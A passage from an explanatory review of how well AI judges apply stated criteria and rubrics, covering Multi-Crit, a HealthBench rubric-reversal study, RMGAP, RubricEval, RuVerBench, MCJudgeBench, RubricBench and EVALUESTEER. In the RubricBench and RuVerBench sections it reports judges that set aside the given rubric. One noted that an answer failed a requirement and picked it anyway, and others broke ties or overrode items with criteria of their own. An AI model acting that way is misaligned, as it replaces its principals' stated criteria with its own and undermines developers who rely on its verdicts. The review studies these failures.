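The 299 open-ended prompts ask for things like captions, and their criteria are completeness, visual grounding, factuality, expressiveness and clarity. The other 126 prompts are reasoning problems, with criteria for visual grounding, logic, factuality, exploration and efficiency. Annotators preferred different answers under different criteria on 315 of the 425 prompts, which gives 782 conflicting pairs of criteria. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 on open-ended prompts and 0.81 on reasoning problems.

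Xiong and colleagues removed most of the easy cues. The two answers usually have similar lengths, and on reasoning problems both are correct or both are wrong. The researchers also dropped every pair on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all preferred the same answer overall. General preference is therefore weak on most pairs, as in the reversal datasets, and the benchmark rarely tests whether a judge follows a criterion that favors an answer that is much worse overall.

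The judge sees one criterion at a time. Write y(c) for the answer that the annotators preferred under criterion c, and ŷ(c) for the judge's choice. Two criteria c and d conflict if y(c) ≠ y(d). The three measures are:

- **Pluralistic accuracy** = prompts on which ŷ(c) = y(c) for every criterion c ÷ all prompts.
- **Conflict matching rate** = conflicting pairs of criteria with ŷ(c) = y(c) and ŷ(d) = y(d) ÷ all conflicting pairs of criteria.
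- **Trade-off sensitivity** = prompts with at least one conflicting pair of criteria for which ŷ(c) ≠ ŷ(d) ÷ all prompts with a conflicting pair.

Suppose the annotators chose A for completeness, A for grounding and B for clarity, and the judge chose A, B and B. Clarity conflicts with both of the other criteria. The judge matches the annotators on one of the two conflicts, completeness–clarity, but not on grounding–clarity. It also counts as sensitive to the trade-off, but it gets no credit for pluralistic accuracy. A judge that chose B, B and A would be wrong every time and would still count as sensitive, because sensitivity doesn't depend on the direction of the change.

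The tables give results in percent for some of the 25 models. InternVL3.5-38B had the highest pluralistic accuracy of the open models, tied with MiMo-VL-7B on reasoning. R1-Reward and UnifiedReward are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned as judges. Squared accuracy helps interpret conflict matching, but it is not one of the benchmark's measures.

Open-ended prompts:

| Judge | Mean accuracy | Accuracy squared | Conflict matching | Trade-off sensitivity | Pluralistic accuracy |
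|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 48.5 | 43.1 | 64.6 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 48.4 | 44.9 | 66.0 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 | 46.9 | 38.5 | 62.6 | 29.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.1 | 42.4 | 33.7 | 64.1 | 30.4 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 63.4 | 40.2 | 39.5 | 65.5 | 29.1 |
| R1-Reward-7B | 55.8 | 31.2 | 20.4 | 45.6 | 17.7 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2 | 30.4 | 8.4 | 16.5 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4 | 29.6 | 17.3 | 36.1 | 9.4 |

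Reasoning prompts:

| Judge | Mean accuracy | Accuracy squared | Conflict matching | Trade-off sensitivity | Pluralistic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80.9 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 83.5 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 | 77.4 | 59.9 | 56.6 | 78.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 48.7 | 55.2 | 84.4 | 41.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 69.8 | 48.7 | 47.7 | 75.2 | 37.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 66.3 | 44.0 | 42.0 | 71.6 | 37.3 |
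| R1-Reward-7B | 54.5 | 29.7 | 24.6 | 62.4 | 19.0 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 59.5 | 35.4 | 13.2 | 22.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.3 | 30.6 | 25.6 | 66.1 | 16.7 |

### What guessing scores on Multi-Crit

A judge that tosses a coin for each criterion gets both verdicts right on a quarter of the conflicting pairs of criteria, so its conflict matching rate is 25%.

The coin-tossing judge's trade-off sensitivity is much higher, because a judge counts as insensitive only if it gives the same verdict under every criterion. With three criteria, coin tosses give the same verdict on all three 25% of the time, so this judge scores 75%, well above o4-mini's 64.6% on open-ended prompts.

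Not every prompt has three criteria. When three criteria split two to one, they produce two conflicting pairs, but the 206 open-ended prompts with a conflict have 501 conflicting pairs, or about 2.4 each. A judge that tossed a coin for each criterion would have a sensitivity of 50% on a prompt with two criteria and 94% on one with five. On any mixture of prompts that averages 2.4 conflicting pairs, its sensitivity would be between 63% and 80%. The highest open-ended sensitivity of any model is 66.5%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A sensitivity of 65% is therefore not evidence that a judge recognises trade-offs.

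A judge that ignores the criterion scores zero on both conflict matching and trade-off sensitivity. It can still score up to 31.1% on pluralistic accuracy for open-ended prompts, because 93 of the 299 prompts have no conflict. Reaching that maximum would require choosing the right answer on all 93, but o4-mini scored only 32.8%, so pluralistic accuracy is weak evidence that a judge follows the criterion on these prompts. On reasoning prompts, a judge that ignores the criterion can score at most 13.5%, and o4-mini scored 53.2%.

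Mean accuracy has the same problem. A judge that always picks the answer favored by more criteria is right two times out of three when the criteria split two to one. If every open-ended prompt had three criteria, such a judge could reach 77% without reading any of them. The 50% guarantee applies only when the criteria for each pair of answers are evenly split.

Conflict matching is therefore the most informative of the three measures, since a judge that ignores the criterion scores 0% and one that guesses scores 25%. By this measure, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 use the criteria, but on open-ended prompts they get both sides of a conflict right less than half the time. R1-Reward and UnifiedReward score lower than guessing would.

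### Verdicts that stick

A judge can fail to get both sides of a conflict right because it misjudges the answers or because its first preference carries over from one criterion to the next. Squaring the judge's accuracy helps separate these causes. If o4-mini were right 69.67% of the time and its errors under different criteria were unrelated, it would get both sides right 0.6967² = 48.5% of the time. Its actual rate is 43.1%.

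If o4-mini's accuracy on the conflicting criteria is also 69.67%, the equation at the start implies that its verdict stayed the same on 53% of these pairs when the criterion changed. Independent errors would have produced 42%. The difference would suggest that o4-mini partly favours one answer regardless of the criterion.

But o4-mini's accuracy on conflicting criteria may be lower than 69.67%, because that average includes prompts without a conflict, where one answer is better on every criterion and the judgment is probably easier. If its accuracy on conflicting criteria were 65.7%, unrelated errors alone would give the 43.1%. Its accuracy on the rest would then be roughly 79%, which is quite possible. The comparison also treats all criteria as equally difficult, but o4-mini's accuracy ranged from 62.5% on clarity to 76.1% on completeness.

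On the reasoning prompts, GPT-4o's conflict matching rate of 55.2% is higher than its squared accuracy of 48.7%. According to Xiong and colleagues, exploration and efficiency are among the criteria that conflict most often on these prompts. GPT-4o was right on 80.2% of exploration judgments and 84.4% of efficiency judgments, compared with 55.2% for factuality. It may do well when exploration and efficiency conflict by choosing the longer answer for exploration and the shorter one for efficiency.

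Trade-off sensitivity is better evidence that o4-mini tends to keep the same verdict when the criterion changes. On a prompt with three criteria, a judge with accuracy a and unrelated errors would score 1 − a(1 − a), which is never below 75% and is 79% at o4-mini's accuracy. With the mixture of prompts that lowers this score most, the judge would still score between 66% and 69%, depending on the accuracy assumed. o4-mini scored 64.6%, with a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain the gap under that extreme mixture but not under a more ordinary one.

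There is no sign of extra sticking in o4-mini's reasoning results, where conflict matching and squared accuracy are almost equal.

UnifiedReward is a much clearer case. It gave the same verdict under every criterion on 83.5% of the open-ended prompts with a conflict, compared with 63.9% for the model it was built from. Xiong and colleagues point out that developers train such judges mostly on overall preferences, which would teach a model to settle on one winner. This kind of training doesn't always have that effect, since R1-Reward gave the same verdict on open-ended prompts slightly less often than the model it was built from.

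Xiong and colleagues report no control for how much a model's judgments vary between identical runs, and they sampled many of the models with some randomness. Random changes in judgments raise trade-off sensitivity, so the scores might be even lower without them. Taking a majority vote over several runs raised o4-mini's pluralistic accuracy on open-ended prompts from 32.8% to 37.1%, which suggests that some of its errors were random.

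### Reversing a medical rubric

In September 2026, Bagaria and colleagues tried a text-only version with single answers. They took 1,000 HealthBench conversations, each with one rubric item, and used Mistral-7B to rewrite each item to require the opposite. Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each generated one set of answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then classified the same answer as satisfying or violating each version of the item.

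The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's. Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were of one kind:

| Verdicts on the two versions | Gemma-7B's answers | Llama-3.1-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One satisfied, one violated | 168 | 322 |
| Both violated | 824 | 646 |
| Both satisfied | 8 | 31 |

Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the judge responds poorly to the criterion. Even the verdicts that did change are weak evidence that it follows the criterion, because they changed about as often as they would if its verdicts on one version of the items were unrelated to its verdicts on the reverse. For Gemma's answers, the judge returned "satisfied" 133 times for one version and 51 times for the other. Of the 168 verdicts that changed, 125 went in one direction and 43 in the other. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, 17.0% of them would differ, and the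 actual figure is 16.8%. For Llama's answers, the expected figure is 32.7% and the actual figure is 32.2%.

That could mean that the judge ignored the reversal, but the reversed items may also be faulty. Suppose an item requires the answer to advise seeing a doctor within a day, and its reversal requires the answer to say that no doctor is needed. An answer that doesn't mention doctors violates both, so the judge should mark both as violated. Only a strict negation, such as "does not advise seeing a doctor", guarantees that an answer satisfies exactly one version. Bagaria and colleagues reviewed reversed items by hand but don't report how many they examined, how many were faulty or whether the items were strict negations. Small models like Gemma-7B leave a lot out, so many of the 824 double violations could be correct.

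The judge was also weak at the basic task of telling whether an answer meets a criterion, and a judge that can't do this is unlikely to notice that the criterion has changed. In a companion experiment, the rubric item stayed the same and Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy it and one to violate it. The judge gave the right verdict on only about 60% of these answers, and in 17.8% of the pairs it got both wrong.

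Bagaria and colleagues don't report a repeat-run control for either experiment, and they sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which makes a model's output fairly random. The experiment is a reason to check small judges before using them with rubrics, but it provides little evidence about the stronger judges that developers used in 2026.

### Four answers and four requests

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) is the largest recent text-only flip test. It starts from existing prompts in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each prompt, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then used all four answers to write four new requests, each meant to make a different answer the best one. For a prompt about armed robbery, one request is for a precise legal definition and another is for an explanation for teenagers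 at a safety workshop. With two paraphrases of every request, the benchmark has 13,164 prompts for 1,097 sets of answers.

Each answer is the best for one request and a wrong choice for the other three. A scalar model that ignored the differences between the requests would therefore score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% at picking the best of four, provided it never gave two answers the same score. The table shows some results in percent. Consistency is how often a model put all four answers in the same order for a request and its two paraphrases.

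| Model | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four answers | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 64.7 | 42.1 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each answer separately | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, scored by DPO | 55.4 | 31.1 | 58.8 |
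| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scoring each answer separately | 43.8 | 20.0 | 49.4 |

The best models score about 20 points higher than a judge that ignores the request. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model does as well as a general model nearly 30 times its size, which fits the scalar models' results on the reversal datasets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct falls below 50%, probably because it often gives two answers the same score, which Zhou and Li count as an error. Ties may also explain DeepSeek-V3.2's low score when it rates answers separately.

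A scalar model that ignored the request would have perfect consistency, so consistency scores should be interpreted with care. The DPO model is the most consistent in the table, but its accuracy is close to that of a model that ignores the request. The very low consistency of models that rank all four answers suggests that much of their ranking changes for no good reason. Some of those changes may come from the new wording and some from randomness, and only repeating the identical request would separate the two.

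RMGAP's scores are far below the 87% that scalar models reached on stated criteria in 2024. Its requests often imply a style without naming it, as the scenarios did, and the four answers differ in several respects at once. The labels may also be less reliable, so label errors could account for some of the missing 30 points. Language models wrote the answers and the requests and did most of the checking. Zhou and Li inspected a random 20% by hand but did not report how often they disagreed with a label.

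The criterion in RMGAP is also part of the user's request, so a reward model can pass by picking the answer that suits the request, as it was already trained to do. A high score wouldn't show that the model can apply a separate criterion set by a developer, especially one the user never mentioned.

Other flip tests give the criterion through examples of past choices. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reverses the labels on a user's example preferences and checks whether the model's prediction changes with them. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) introduces a reward model that learns a criterion from up to 64 example preferences at the time of judging. When the examples reversed the usual preference, the model followed them with up to 89% accuracy, even where that meant choosing the more harmful or dishonest answer.

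## Checking judges one rubric item at a time

Many developers give a judge one answer and a rubric instead of two answers to compare. The judge marks each rubric item as met or not met, and a program adds up the marks, often with weights. Researchers test the marking by giving the judge a prompt, an answer and one rubric item, then comparing its verdict with a gold label.

A prompt in *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The answer, "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree.", meets the items on sentence count and grammar but fails the third because "near", "lone" and "tree" contain an "e". A judge that rates the answer highly as a whole may accept all three items.

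### Totals that agree when the items do not

Suppose an answer meets seven of ten rubric items. A judge wrongly rejects two of the seven and wrongly accepts two of the other three. Its total of seven is correct, but it is wrong on four items and has found only one of the three faults. In general, if a judge wrongly accepts *a* items and wrongly rejects *r*, it makes *a* + *r* errors, but its total is off by only *a* − *r*. When items have different weights, the errors may not cancel. If the two wrongly accepted items are worth three points each and the two wrongly rejected ones are worth one each, the total is four points too high.

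*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a real case of partial cancelling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded reports from three AI research systems against 931 weighted items. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but they gave the same verdict on only 78.5% of the items (Cohen's kappa 0.53). Gemini's totals averaged about 73% and Claude's about 63%. Ignoring the weights, these figures imply that Gemini alone accepted about 16% of the items and Claude alone about 6%, so about half of the disagreements cancelled out in the totals.

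This matters little to someone who only wants to rank three systems, but it matters more to a developer who uses the verdicts to find a model's weaknesses or to reward it for each item it meets.

### When most items are met

Responses from capable models meet most items in a typical rubric, so plain accuracy is misleading. If 80 of 100 items are met, a judge that always answers "met" is 80% accurate.

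Two measures correct for this. **Balanced accuracy** averages the share of met items that the judge accepts and the share of unmet items that it rejects. **Macro F1** averages the F1 scores for the two verdicts. The F1 score for "met" is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of met items the judge accepts, FP the number of unmet items it accepts, and FN the number of met items it rejects. The F1 score for "not met" uses the same formula but replaces TP with TN, the number of unmet items the judge rejects.

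The table compares three judges on the 100 items. The careful judge accepts 64 of the 80 met items and rejects 15 of the 20 unmet ones.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 80 | 50 | 0.44 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 0.45 |
| Careful judge | 79 | 77.5 | 0.72 |

On plain accuracy, the careful judge loses to one that never reads the answer. The other two measures put it far ahead.

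Macro F1 still depends on the share of items that are met. If half the items were met and the careful judge kept the same accuracy on met items and on unmet items, its balanced accuracy would stay at 77.5%, but its macro F1 would rise to 0.77. Macro F1 scores from test sets with different shares of met items are therefore not strictly comparable.

MCJudgeBench shows how much the choice of measure matters. Of its 653 gold labels, 555 are "yes" and the rest are "partial" or "no". A judge that always answered "yes" would score 85.0% on plain accuracy, beating eight of the eleven model settings that Lee and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on (80.9%). Its macro F1 would be only 0.31, while the tested settings score between 0.44 and 0.64. Lee and colleagues report both measures and warn against relying on accuracy alone.

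Unmet items can also outnumber met ones. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses macro F1 because they did in its data. Two other medical benchmarks, *ClinConsensus* (2026) and *LiveMedBench* (2026), use macro F1 too, following HealthBench.

### Agreement with physicians and expert graders

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, came with an early check of its judge on individual rubric items. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a rubric item. The benchmark's grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against these verdicts, agreeing with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

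That agreement is modest. Most combinations have two physicians' verdicts, and the two physicians agree about 77.5% of the time. Since 77.0% of the verdicts are "met", a judge that always answered "met" would agree with a physician almost as often as another physician does. Its macro F1 would be clearly lower, though. Assuming two verdicts per combination, these figures imply about 0.44 for that judge and 0.68 for one physician against another.

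A judge can do better than match a physician. Where two physicians disagree, any verdict contradicts one of them, but a judge that got every undisputed combination right could still reach about 0.86, well above GPT-4.1's score.

Newer judges score at a similar level. *MeditronFO* (2026) measured 0.698 for Google's open model Gemma-4-31B on the same 29,511 combinations, compared with 0.672 for the physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, also checked English-language graders on 52 of the original cases, where they scored 0.667 to 0.674, below the physicians' 0.728. The MeditronFO comparison is the stronger evidence because it covers about 70 times as many combinations.

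Graders that agree with physicians about equally well can still give different total scores. MeditronFO's grader scored the low-effort answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b higher overall than GPT-4.1 had scored the same model's high-effort answers. The difference between the graders varied by type of item, so the researchers could not remove it by subtracting a constant, and they did not compare their scores with published ones.

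*PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI's test of whether AI agents can replicate research papers, organizes each rubric as a tree. For each of the smallest requirements, the judge receives the paper, the requirement and the relevant files, and gives a yes-or-no verdict. A companion test, JudgeEval, compares the verdicts with experts' grades on submissions for five papers. The AI data company Scale reports that OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, reached an F1 of 0.83. This is higher than the HealthBench scores, but the tasks are too different to rank the judges this way, since it is usually easier to tell whether a program contains a particular function than whether a reply hedges appropriately.

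### Three benchmarks from 2026

HealthBench and PaperBench each check judges in one field. Three benchmarks from 2026 test verdicts on single rubric items more broadly. RubricEval (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers instruction following in chat. RuVerBench, from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, covers the long outputs of research and coding agents. MCJudgeBench covers prompts that set several constraints at once.

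| | RubricEval | RuVerBench | MCJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 3,486 (2,034 easy, 1,452 hard) | 2,458 (1,615 research, 843 coding) | 653, on 141 prompts |
| Source of items | Six instruction-following benchmarks | Three research benchmarks and one coding benchmark | Two instruction-following benchmarks |
| Gold labels | AI judges, with a human check of 160 | Two groups of people, then adjudication | People |
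| Best score | 89.9% easy, 84.8% hard (balanced accuracy) | 94.7% research, 89.4% coding (balanced accuracy) | 0.637 (macro F1) |

**RubricEval** started with 20,685 rubric items that people had written or checked, and answers from nine open models. Four AI judges marked each answer against its whole list of items in one pass, and Pan and colleagues discarded every item on which all four agreed. The judges then marked each remaining item separately. If they now agreed, the item went into the easy set. If they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the judges' arguments and gave their own verdicts. Items on which those two models agreed formed the hard set, and Pan and colleagues dropped the rest.

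On every hard item, at least one of the four judges was right and at least one was wrong. The four therefore averaged between 25% and 75% on the hard set in that round, whatever their ability. This helps explain the low scores of GPT-4.1 (63.1%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (55.7%), which were among the four. GPT-4o wasn't one of the four judges but still scored only 56.0%, close to guessing. o3, which helped write the labels, scored highest at 84.8%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0% and had no part in writing the labels.

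The hard set is of limited use for evaluating judges better than these. On a separate set with human labels, the method used to label the hard set matched the human labels on 85.4% of disputed items. If the hard set's labels are about as reliable, a judge that always agreed with people would also score about 85%.

**RuVerBench** has more reliable labels. It first removed items that were ambiguous, subjective or impossible to check. Hired annotators and an internal group then labelled the remaining items independently. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.81, and the team resolved the rest by rechecking the evidence. This took about 500 hours of work.

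The two human groups averaged 94.5% on research and 90.5% on coding against the final labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly exceeds the human average on research, and GPT-5.4 comes within about a point of it on coding. The comparison slightly favours the humans because their verdict became the final label wherever the two groups agreed.

The coding scores are less precise than you might expect from 843 items, because only 145 of the items are unmet and balanced accuracy gives those 145 half the weight. RuVerBench also weights its four categories equally, although two of them, planning and tools, have only about 90 items each. If about a sixth of those items are unmet, changing the verdict on one unmet item moves the overall score by almost a point. GPT-5.4's three-point lead over Gemini on coding could therefore come from a few verdicts.

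**MCJudgeBench** has a similar problem, with 65 "no" labels and 33 "partial" ones. Its human labels are consistent. Three annotators labelled the same tenth of the prompts and reached a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among several raters) of 0.88. Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct to generate the answers because a stronger model would have made fewer mistakes for judges to find.

Each judge also evaluated the same constraints five times, with some randomness in its output. Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning, gave differing verdicts on 2.9% of constraints, while Llama 3.2 3B did so on 35.4%. More consistent verdicts were not always more accurate. Turning on reasoning raised Haiku's macro F1 from 0.585 to 0.603 but also raised the share of constraints on which its verdicts differed to 14.1%.

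### Which items judges get wrong

RubricEval's results by type of item mostly don't show judges struggling with counting or with items that forbid something, even though a judge has to check the whole answer to confirm that a word never appears. The table gives plain accuracy in percent for four judges.

| Type of item | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
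| Completing the task | 73.5 | 86.6 | 66.3 | 72.4 | 74.7 |
| Keeping to a role | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 77.6 | 75.6 |
| Quality | 74.8 | 83.2 | 72.5 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
| Required content | 77.1 | 86.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |
| Counts and limits | 78.6 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 88.6 | 80.6 |
| Forbidden content | 80.4 | 87.8 | 71.4 | 83.9 | 80.9 |
| Order | 80.0 | 94.7 | 61.3 | 89.3 | 81.3 |
| All 13 types | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 | 79.1 |

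Forbidden content is slightly easier to check for than required content on average. Counting and ordering are hard for GPT-4o but not for o3-mini, which reasons before it answers. Judges do worst on item types that leave the most to interpretation, such as whether an answer sounds like "a painfully shy 11 year old girl". These results cover only disputed items, so if judges nearly always agree on counts, the few counting items in the set are unusual.

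Other results also suggest that interpretation is the main difficulty. In RuVerBench's research half, 16 of 18 judges did better on format than on logic, the category that includes implicit conditions. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic. In the Autorubric comparison, the two judges disagreed on 27.9% of items about critical analysis and about 15% of items asking for a list or for depth.

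Judges also struggle with partly met items. In MCJudgeBench, most judges labelled "partial" cases "yes" more often than "partial". RuVerBench found the same habit in the judges' explanations. In one case, an item required a table row to include a study's title, an F-test and a measure of diversification. Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row with none of them because the row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite error when it rejected an answer that described a safeguard because the answer did not explicitly call the safeguard necessary.

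Some errors occur because the judge applies a general norm, such as the usually good practice of matching the user's language, instead of the rubric item. One coding item required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted this because the user's prompt was in English. Flip tests are designed to expose this failure, while an item benchmark catches it only where an item happens to conflict with such a norm.

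Long outputs make the task harder, especially for small models. The research reports average about 7,100 tokens and the coding logs about 49,400. Qwen3.5-9B falls from 88.1% on research to 71.6% on coding, while GPT-5.4 falls only from 91.4% to 89.4%. The human average also falls by four points, so the coding items are probably harder in themselves, but that can't explain all of Qwen's 16.5-point drop. A judge may have to check every tool call in a log to confirm that the agent always read a file before editing it. Across all 18 judges, the weakest coding categories were tool use and rules, but the four strongest judges did better on rules than on whether the agent had completed its task.

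### One item per call or the whole list

A judge can check a whole rubric in one call or make a separate call for each item, which costs more. Pan and colleagues found that separate calls worked much better. When GPT-4.1 reasoned first, it scored 82.2% on single items and 70.4% on whole lists.

RubricEval's design inflates that gap. The easy set consists of items on which the four judges disagreed when they saw the whole list but agreed when they saw each item in a separate call. That shared verdict became the gold label, and GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges. GPT-4.1 gains 16 points from separate calls on the easy items but only 4 on the hard items, whose labels come from o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

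RuVerBench's human labels allow a fairer comparison, which its researchers ran on a fifth of the items. For research reports, putting up to four items in a call changed scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. For coding logs, most judges lost 20 to 35 points with five items per call, which brought some close to guessing. Some of this loss may come from malformed output, because the researchers gave random verdicts to responses they could not parse. But grouping items clearly lowers scores on long logs. MCJudgeBench gives judges the whole list of constraints at once, so separate calls might improve their scores too, though the answers they judge are far shorter.

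On the same fifth of the items, a stricter instruction to accept an item only if the answer meets it explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The subset has only about 30 unmet coding items, so even changes this large may come from a few verdicts.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict raised coding scores by up to 4.5 points, mostly within the first five votes. Voting helps only on items the judge usually gets right. Taking the majority of three votes would raise a judge's accuracy on an item from 80% to 90%, but would lower it from 30% to 22%. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding items, and its score fell by 3.6 points with nine votes.

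Adding different judges helps less than one might hope. RuVerBench reports that the errors of the three best-known closed models overlapped by an average of 16.1% in its research half, and describes this as low. If that figure is the share of two models' combined errors that both made, unrelated errors would overlap by only about 4%.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found stronger evidence of shared errors. It compared AI judges with Jev, a fast model that returns only probabilities, on seven datasets with human labels. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the AI judges' verdicts made the same mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were unrelated. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these judges improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

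### Choosing criteria and applying them

In all of these tests, the judge receives the rubric items. On RubricBench, by Zhang and colleagues, judges did far better with an expert's rubric than with one they wrote themselves. The gap shows how much accuracy a judge loses by choosing its own criteria. Mistakes in applying the criteria account for at most the errors that remain with the expert's rubric. The table gives results for five of the seven judges, in percent.

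| Judge | Right, own rubric | Right, expert rubric | Wrong, expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.0 | 85.3 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4 | 82.5 | 17.5 |

Using the expert's rubric removed between half and two thirds of each judge's errors, so choosing criteria was a larger problem than applying them on these pairs. Of the seven judges, Gemini 3 Pro was the best at choosing criteria but slightly worse than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash at applying them.

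Zhang and colleagues tested five methods of having judges generate their own rubrics, and between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched nothing in the experts' rubrics. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' items. For a request to convert any SQL query into a MongoDB one, the expert's rubric required the answer to state that covering all cases is unrealistic, while the model's rubric required particular software libraries that the user had never mentioned.

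Writing more rubrics did not help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 48.0% with four of its own and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two items drawn at random from the expert's rubric, 17 points more than with a complete rubric it wrote itself.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs with misleading answers and unstated requirements, where a judge that misses the point of a request is more likely to choose wrongly. Part of the gap also comes from hints in the experts' rubrics. The column for expert rubrics is the relevant one for a developer who supplies the rubric, and even with those rubrics the better judges choose the wrong answer in about one pair in six.

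Not all of those mistakes are failures to apply the rubric, since some of the human preferences behind the gold labels are debatable. But Zhang and colleagues describe cases in which a judge assessed an item correctly and then disregarded the result. One rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that the second answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. In another case, both answers met every item, and the judge broke the tie with a criterion of its own.

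Benchmarks of single verdicts can't detect this, because they don't test how the judge combines its verdicts into a choice. A developer can avoid the problem by having a program add up the verdicts, but the program needs weights. With equal weights, an answer that meets four minor items and fails the essential one beats an answer that meets only the essential one.

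## Judging on behalf of a described user

A principle such as "prefer concise answers" applies directly to the answers being compared, but most statements in a user profile have nothing to do with the question. A profile may record that the user trusts the courts, reads a daily newspaper, worries about crime and does not consider God important. If this user asks "Should I believe in God?", the judge has to find the last statement, work out which answer it favours and ignore the others. A judge that can apply each statement in isolation may still fail to find the relevant one among 200.

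### Invented users with known preferences

Ghate, Liu and colleagues built *EVALUESTEER* in October 2025 to test this. The values in its profiles come from the World Values Survey, whose latest wave covers about 94,000 people. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarise the survey's answers on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put quality of life first.

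Ghate and colleagues used ten survey questions to place respondents on these axes and found 18 distinct combinations of values. For each combination, they picked the respondent with the most varied answers and turned that person's answers into about 200 sentences such as "I have confidence in the police".

The style preferences are invented. Each user prefers answers that are long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold. These four choices give 16 style profiles, which combine with the 18 value profiles to make 288 users.

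There are 24 conversations. Each one matches a survey statement with a related question from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked to language models and rated the answers. GPT-4o wrote two replies that lean towards opposite sides of the statement without quoting it, and further prompts produced contrasting versions of each reply in all four style families. For every user, conversation and style family, the judge sees six pairs:

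- In two pairs, the replies differ in stance but have the same style.
- In one pair, the reply with the user's stance also has the user's preferred style.
- In one pair, the reply with the user's stance has the style the user dislikes.
- In two pairs, the replies share a stance and differ only in style.

The correct reply is the one with the user's stance in the first four pairs and the one in the preferred style in the last two. The test has 18 × 16 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 pairs, but it is less varied than that number suggests, because the judgments about values involve only 18 × 24 = 432 combinations of a respondent and a survey statement, repeated in different styles.

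One item uses the question about believing in God. The user does not consider God important and likes long, complex, tentative and warm answers. Both replies are long. The correct one describes how some people find meaning in faith and others in relationships, hobbies or secular philosophy. The other presents faith as a source of purpose and strength.

### From one statement to 200

Ghate and colleagues tested four general models as judges (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two Skywork reward models. They used eleven prompt settings, one of which had no profile. Five others gave the judge profile information. One of these included all the values, one included all the styles, and three included both and either prioritized values, prioritized style or set no priority. The last five repeated these with an instruction to reason step by step.

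The best judge scored 42% without a profile and just under 75% with a full one. With only the relevant statements, the best models scored over 99%.

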